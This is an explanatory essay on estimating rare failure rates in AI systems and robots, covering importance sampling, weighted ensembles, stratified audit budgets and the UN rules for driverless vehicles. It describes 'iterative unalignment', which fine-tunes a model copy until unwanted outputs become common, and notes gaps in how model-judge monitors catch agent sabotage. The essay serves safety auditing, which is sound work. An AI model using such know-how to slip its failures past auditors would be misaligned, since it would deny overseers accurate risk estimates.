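A failure can be too rare to appear in any sample that people could read and still happen every day. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), so a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur more than 2,500 times a day. The section on rare failures describes techniques that three methods published in 2026 adapt to language models.

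Kim and colleagues vary the names and numbers in a question, using the cross-entropy method to favour those that appeared in earlier failures, with a defensive mixture as a safeguard. For one model and problem, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. It also separated models that ordinary scores would rank as equal. Two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

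The gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. Kim and colleagues take a majority vote over several answers to each question, which removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. For one model, raising the number of answers from 4 to 16 increased the gain from 3.7x to 16.4x. But the failure rate for a user who asks only once may be quite different from that of a vote.

The method also needs some failures to work from. Kim and colleagues left out pairs of model and problem that produced too few failures, and the failure rates they report are mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, higher than the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) in the title. The problems also have short templates and known answers, which most agent tasks lack.

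*Iterative unalignment*, the method of Yang and colleagues, keeps the prompt fixed and varies the reply. It copies the model and adjusts the copy's weights until the unwanted event becomes common. The copy then serves as the proposal distribution for sampling replies.

Because a reply's importance weight is a product over all its tokens, small changes accumulate. If the copy makes every token of a 1,000-token reply 1% more likely, the reply's weight is 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 21,000. To control the weights, the training penalises the copy for moving away from the original and adjusts the penalty according to the effective sample size. The training also needs a smooth score that rises as the event gets closer, but it doesn't need examples of the rare event itself, as some earlier methods did.

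Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, in the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the compute used to train the copy. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 replies from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were off by no more than a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude), on average. That may be enough to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell whether an update has halved a risk.

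The tests used models that are small by current standards, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many samples. The most impressive gains concern whether particular tokens appear in a text. It is much harder to construct a smooth score for whether an agent has sabotaged a project.

Liu and colleagues avoid building a proposal at all. Their *weighted ensemble* uses only the original model and moves effort between unfinished replies:

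1. It starts N replies, each with a weight of 1/N, and lets the model write the first part of each.
2. At a checkpoint, it groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. The model's own internal activity can supply this signal.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places. It fills them by drawing replies from the group, copying some and dropping others, and divides the group's total weight equally among them.
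4. The model continues from there to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the replies in which the event occurred.

Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished replies look harmless and two look worrying. After the regrouping, there are 50 of each. Each harmless-looking reply has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each worrying one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the worrying replies and none of the others end in the event, the estimated probability of the event is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. This method resembles multilevel splitting, which discards episodes that have not come close enough to the event, but it keeps some of the harmless-looking replies in case the signal is wrong.

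Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped. A poor signal only makes it less precise, although a small run can then miss the event entirely, as can an importance sample with a bad predictor. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than random sampling on several safety tasks, with both small models and large recent ones. It needs no extra training, and an auditor who changes the definition of the event can reuse the same replies. However, using that signal requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside auditors rarely have.

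In this setting, a learned evaluator usually decides whether the event occurred, and its mistakes matter more as the event gets rarer. Suppose a model writes a dangerous reply once in a million times, and the evaluator wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. Any unbiased method will give an average estimate of about 11 in a million, because it measures how often the evaluator flags a reply. Someone should read the flagged replies that contribute most to such an estimate before trusting it.

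Iterative unalignment and weighted ensembles also give the rate for only one prompt. To estimate the rate in deployment, the auditor has to repeat the estimate over a random sample of real prompts and average the results, and a few unusual prompts may account for most of the risk. Part of an agent's transcript comes from tools and websites, so a weighted ensemble has to copy the agent's environment along with its unfinished transcript. This is possible in a simulated network, but the live internet can't be restored to its state before the agent sent a message.

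## Dividing an audit budget between random and targeted episodes

An auditor with a fixed number of episodes must decide how many to draw at random and how many to aim at situations that look dangerous. If the auditor can sort situations into known groups, there is an exact rule for estimating the overall failure rate with the fewest episodes. Ruling out failures that nobody has thought of takes far more episodes, and the rule does not help with that.

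### Sampling each kind of situation separately

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor runs a chosen number of episodes from each group and combines the results using the groups' true shares. If group g makes up a share w of real episodes and a fraction p̂ of its test episodes fail, the estimate is

Σ w p̂, added up over the groups.

The estimate's squared standard error is Σ w²σ²/n, summed over the groups, where w is a group's share, n is the number of episodes run from it, and σ is the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a group that fails with probability f, σ = √(f(1 − f)). Running one more episode from a group reduces the sum by about w²σ²/n². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every group, since otherwise the auditor could reduce the error by moving an episode between groups. The number of episodes from each group should therefore be proportional to wσ.

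| Start | Share in use, w | Standard deviation, σ | w × σ | Share of test episodes | Episodes out of 620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.000995 | 66.6% | 413 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 33.4% | 207 |

For the warehouse robot, stratified sampling gives a relative standard error of 10% with about 620 episodes, compared with 710 for the best importance-sampling proposal and 167,000 for random sampling. Stratified sampling does slightly better than importance sampling because the auditor fixes the numbers of B and C starts instead of leaving them to chance.

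The exact split between B and C matters little, since an even split would take about 690 episodes. But if the auditor stratifies and keeps the groups in their true proportions, the audit needs 97,000 episodes, because nearly all of them are A starts. Most of the saving therefore comes from not testing A.

When episodes in some groups take longer, the auditor allocates episodes in proportion to each group's w × σ divided by the square root of the time per episode. If a C episode takes four times as long as a B episode because someone has to wet the floor, the best ratio of B to C episodes changes from about 2:1 to 4:1.

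In practice the auditor has to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot, which can go wrong when failures are rare. Fifty B starts have a 61% chance of producing no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the rule assigns B no more episodes and the final estimate settles near 0.0005, which is C's contribution alone. The auditor can avoid this by setting a minimum number of episodes for every group or by adding one imaginary failure to each group's pilot results.

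### The cost of checking that A is safe

The rule gives A no episodes because A's failure rate in the table is zero, which a real auditor would not know. Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that A adds less than 0.0001 to the overall failure probability, about one sixth of the known risk. The failure probability from an A start must then be below 0.0001/0.989, and by the 3/n bound, showing this takes about 30,000 episodes in A without a failure. At the pace of the robot station described earlier, the 620 episodes take less than two days and the 30,000 take twelve weeks.

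The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If A starts fail once in 20,000 episodes, they add only 0.00005 to the failure rate, half of what the auditor would accept, but the chance of 30,000 episodes without a failure is just 22%. For an 80% chance, A starts must fail no more than about once in 130,000 episodes.

Dividing A into smaller groups does not reduce the number of episodes needed. When no failures occur, the upper limit on the combined failure rate is about three times the largest value of w/n among the groups, where w is a group's share of A's starts and n is the number of episodes run from it. Suppose 80% of A's starts happen by day and 20% at night. If the auditor runs 30,000 episodes without a failure, the limit on A's failure rate is 0.016% when they are split evenly between day and night, and 0.01% when they are split 80:20. The proportional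 split, which random sampling gives on average, therefore sets the lowest limit on unknown failures, but the best allocation for measuring known failures includes no episodes from A.

The same imbalance arises in the earlier example of a model judge that flagged about 1,050 of 100,000 transcripts. People would have to read about 5,000 of the transcripts the judge passed, and find no faults, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 60 of all those it passed are faulty.

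### Assumptions that could lower the cost

An auditor can do with fewer clean episodes only by assuming something about the policy or its environment.

An auditor can assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Suppose the auditor measures the distance by which the robot clears a box, and knows that moving the box by 1 centimetre changes this distance by at most 2 centimetres. If the robot clears a box by 20 centimetres, it would also clear a box anywhere within 10 centimetres of that position. Ten such tests cover an aisle two metres wide. But each added condition multiplies the number of tests, so ten values for each of six conditions require a million tests. Someone also has to justify the 2-centimetre limit. The physics of braking may support it, but a neural network that recognises boxes in camera images may change its output abruptly after a small change in the light.

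Dietrich and colleagues make a weaker assumption of this kind when they look for dangerous starts. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby starts have similar outcomes and predictions are less certain far from tested starts. At each step, their algorithm either draws a start uniformly at random or picks an uncertain one near the predicted border between success and failure. The random draws keep it from concentrating on one stretch of the border. A wrong model only makes their final upper limit looser.

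A failure predictor could also reduce the amount of testing by showing which A starts need it, but the auditor would have to know how often the predictor misses a dangerous start. Checking this on random starts that the predictor rates as safe requires the same large sample as before. The auditor might instead rely on the predictor's record with earlier versions of the robot. Suppose developers had tested 20 earlier versions exhaustively and the predictor had never missed an important group of failures. Even if the next version is comparable to those 20, the auditor can only conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a miss is below about 14%. Each version counts as one independent test of the predictor, however many episodes the developers ran on it.

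Uesato and colleagues offer a way to rely less on the predictor. The tester can accept starts in proportion to the predicted failure chance raised to a power below one-half, rather than to its square root, which spreads the episodes more evenly. A power of zero gives ordinary random sampling. Lowering the power helps when the predictor underestimates a danger, but a start with a predicted failure chance of exactly zero still gets no episodes unless the power is zero.

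Formal verification could remove the need for random tests of A, but the auditor would then have to check that the real system matches the one in the proof. In the braking test of Dietrich and colleagues, some starts that were calculated to be safe led to crashes because the simulated car had weaker brakes than the car in the calculation. Proving that a neural network always drives safely is usually impractical, but a developer might prove it for a simple emergency brake that overrides the network whenever a sensor detects something too close. The auditor could then use the test episodes to check whether the sensor detects every obstacle and the brake works on every floor.

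### Random, then targeted, then random again

An auditor usually knows too little at the start to apply the allocation rule, so it makes sense to work in stages. An initial random pass gives a rough failure rate and shows how often each kind of start occurs. The auditor can use the failures and near misses from this pass to aim a targeted search, which can find rarer failures and their causes. After the developers fix these failures, the auditor measures the repaired policy on a fresh random sample.

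A random sample also provides a check on the targeted one. In an aircraft example, *Policy Validation* estimates the same collision probability from random starts and from starts chosen to be dangerous. The targeted sample contained 939 collisions and the random one 246, and by 50,000 runs the two estimates agreed. A difference larger than chance allows would have suggested an error in the weights or the simulator. The check works only if failures are common enough to appear in the random sample.

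The last sample has to be fresh because the developers repaired the policy until it handled the old failures. Rerunning those episodes shows whether the repair fixed them, but not how often the policy fails elsewhere. The repair may also have added a fault. For example, a robot retrained to brake on wet floors might also brake suddenly on polished dry ones and drop its load, which would turn some A starts into failures.

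Developers can infer little about how many faults remain from the number they have fixed. Suppose a random pass of 5,000 episodes reveals five different faults, and the developers fix them all. If each fault appeared ten times, other faults are probably rare, because one about as common as these would almost certainly have appeared too. If each appeared only once, there may well be many more like them still unseen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the combined probability of all unseen faults is the number of faults seen exactly once, divided by the number of episodes. It is zero in the first case and 5/5,000, or 0.1%, in the second. The estimate is rough, and it requires random episodes, since a targeted search may find the same fault ten times just by returning to the same place.

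A successful repair can also be hard to confirm. Suppose developers reduce the failure rate on C starts to 1%, the same as on B starts. The overall failure probability falls from 0.0006 to 0.00011. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0006, the auditor needs about 5,000 episodes without a failure, but the repaired robot has a 42% chance of failing at least once in that many. The auditor should therefore plan a larger sample that allows for a few failures.

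Repeating the cycle until a sample contains no failures makes it much more likely that a robot that has not improved will pass. A robot that still fails at the old rate has a 5% chance of passing any one test of 5,000 episodes, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the auditor can limit the chance to 0.5% for each of the ten tests, which raises the requirement to about 8,800 episodes without a failure per test.

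Recordings from a limited release may be the cheapest source of large numbers of ordinary episodes. They also have the advantage of coming from real use, but any failures during the release can have real consequences.

### Ordinary and critical scenarios in the UN rules for driverless vehicles

Regulators of driverless vehicles have to combine the same kinds of evidence. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires simulated,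 test-track and real-world testing, a *safety case* (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after release.

The testing has to cover nominal, critical and failure situations. An earlier law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since been amended, gives an idea of what these terms mean. Its original text defines nominal scenarios as foreseeable, non-critical traffic situations. Critical scenarios involve edge cases, such as exceptionally improbable conditions, or shortcomings of the system, and lead to emergency operation. Failure scenarios are those in which a component such as a sensor breaks down, not episodes that end badly. The definition of a critical scenario links rarity with danger, so a manufacturer that follows it still has to check for dangerous situations that are common.

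In a session report included in UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer therefore has to justify much of its own mix of scenarios. This makes it harder to train a car to pass a fixed list of tests, but gives the manufacturer a great deal of discretion. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned US regulators in comments on the draft that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a documentation exercise.

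Confirmatory tests are one safeguard. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios could fall within, at the boundary of or outside the conditions the system is designed for. Such tests are a targeted search by someone other than the manufacturer, so they can expose a false claim but cannot provide a crash rate. Calculating that rate requires monitoring vehicles in use, with manufacturers also reporting how far the vehicles drove. Consumer Reports likewise considers crash counts insufficient without data such as the miles travelled with the system engaged.

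As of October 2026, the UN Regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months (United Nations, 2026). A UNECE official expects it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own procedures (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The working party GRVA (2026) has submitted guidance on applying the rules in nominal, critical and failure situations, which is listed for the forum's November session.

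### What an audit report must state

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to describe how they selected their scenarios, what methods they used, what they found and how uncertain the results are. An audit report that includes clips must similarly give the source distribution, the selection rule, the number of episodes run, the number viewed and any weights, or readers cannot tell what the clips represent. The table shows how an auditor could report two sets of clips of the warehouse robot.

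| | Clips from a random sample | Clips from a stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | Ordinary trips in one warehouse, March to May | Staged B and C starts, with true shares taken from the same warehouse's logs |
| Selection rule | The five lowest-scoring trips | Ten failures drawn at random from all failures |
| Episodes run | 10,000, of which 6 failed | 413 B starts, of which 4 failed, and 207 C starts, of which 104 failed |
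| Episodes viewed | 5 | 10 |
| Weights | Equal for the 10,000 trips, none for the five clips | 0.015 for B and 0.003 for C, with A untested |

In the stratified sample, 17% of episodes failed, so the auditor needs the weights to recover the true rate of 0.06%. C starts make up 96% of the failures in that sample but only about 83% of the failures in use. For the clips to show failures in their true proportions, the auditor should select each failure with probability proportional to its weight.

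Clips found by a search method such as REACT or adaptive stress testing usually have no valid weights, and the report should say so. It should also state how much computing power the searches used, including those that found nothing. For any sample, readers need to know which version of the policy the auditor tested, what counted as a failure, and whether the auditor set the number of episodes in advance or stopped after seeing the results. If a language model reviewed the episodes, the report should give its error rate on episodes that people have checked.

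Many people will see a clip without reading the report, so the most important facts belong in the clip's caption. The caption for a C failure could read, "The aisle was partly blocked and the floor was wet. The robot failed in 104 of 207 staged runs like this one. About one trip in 1,000 starts in these conditions."
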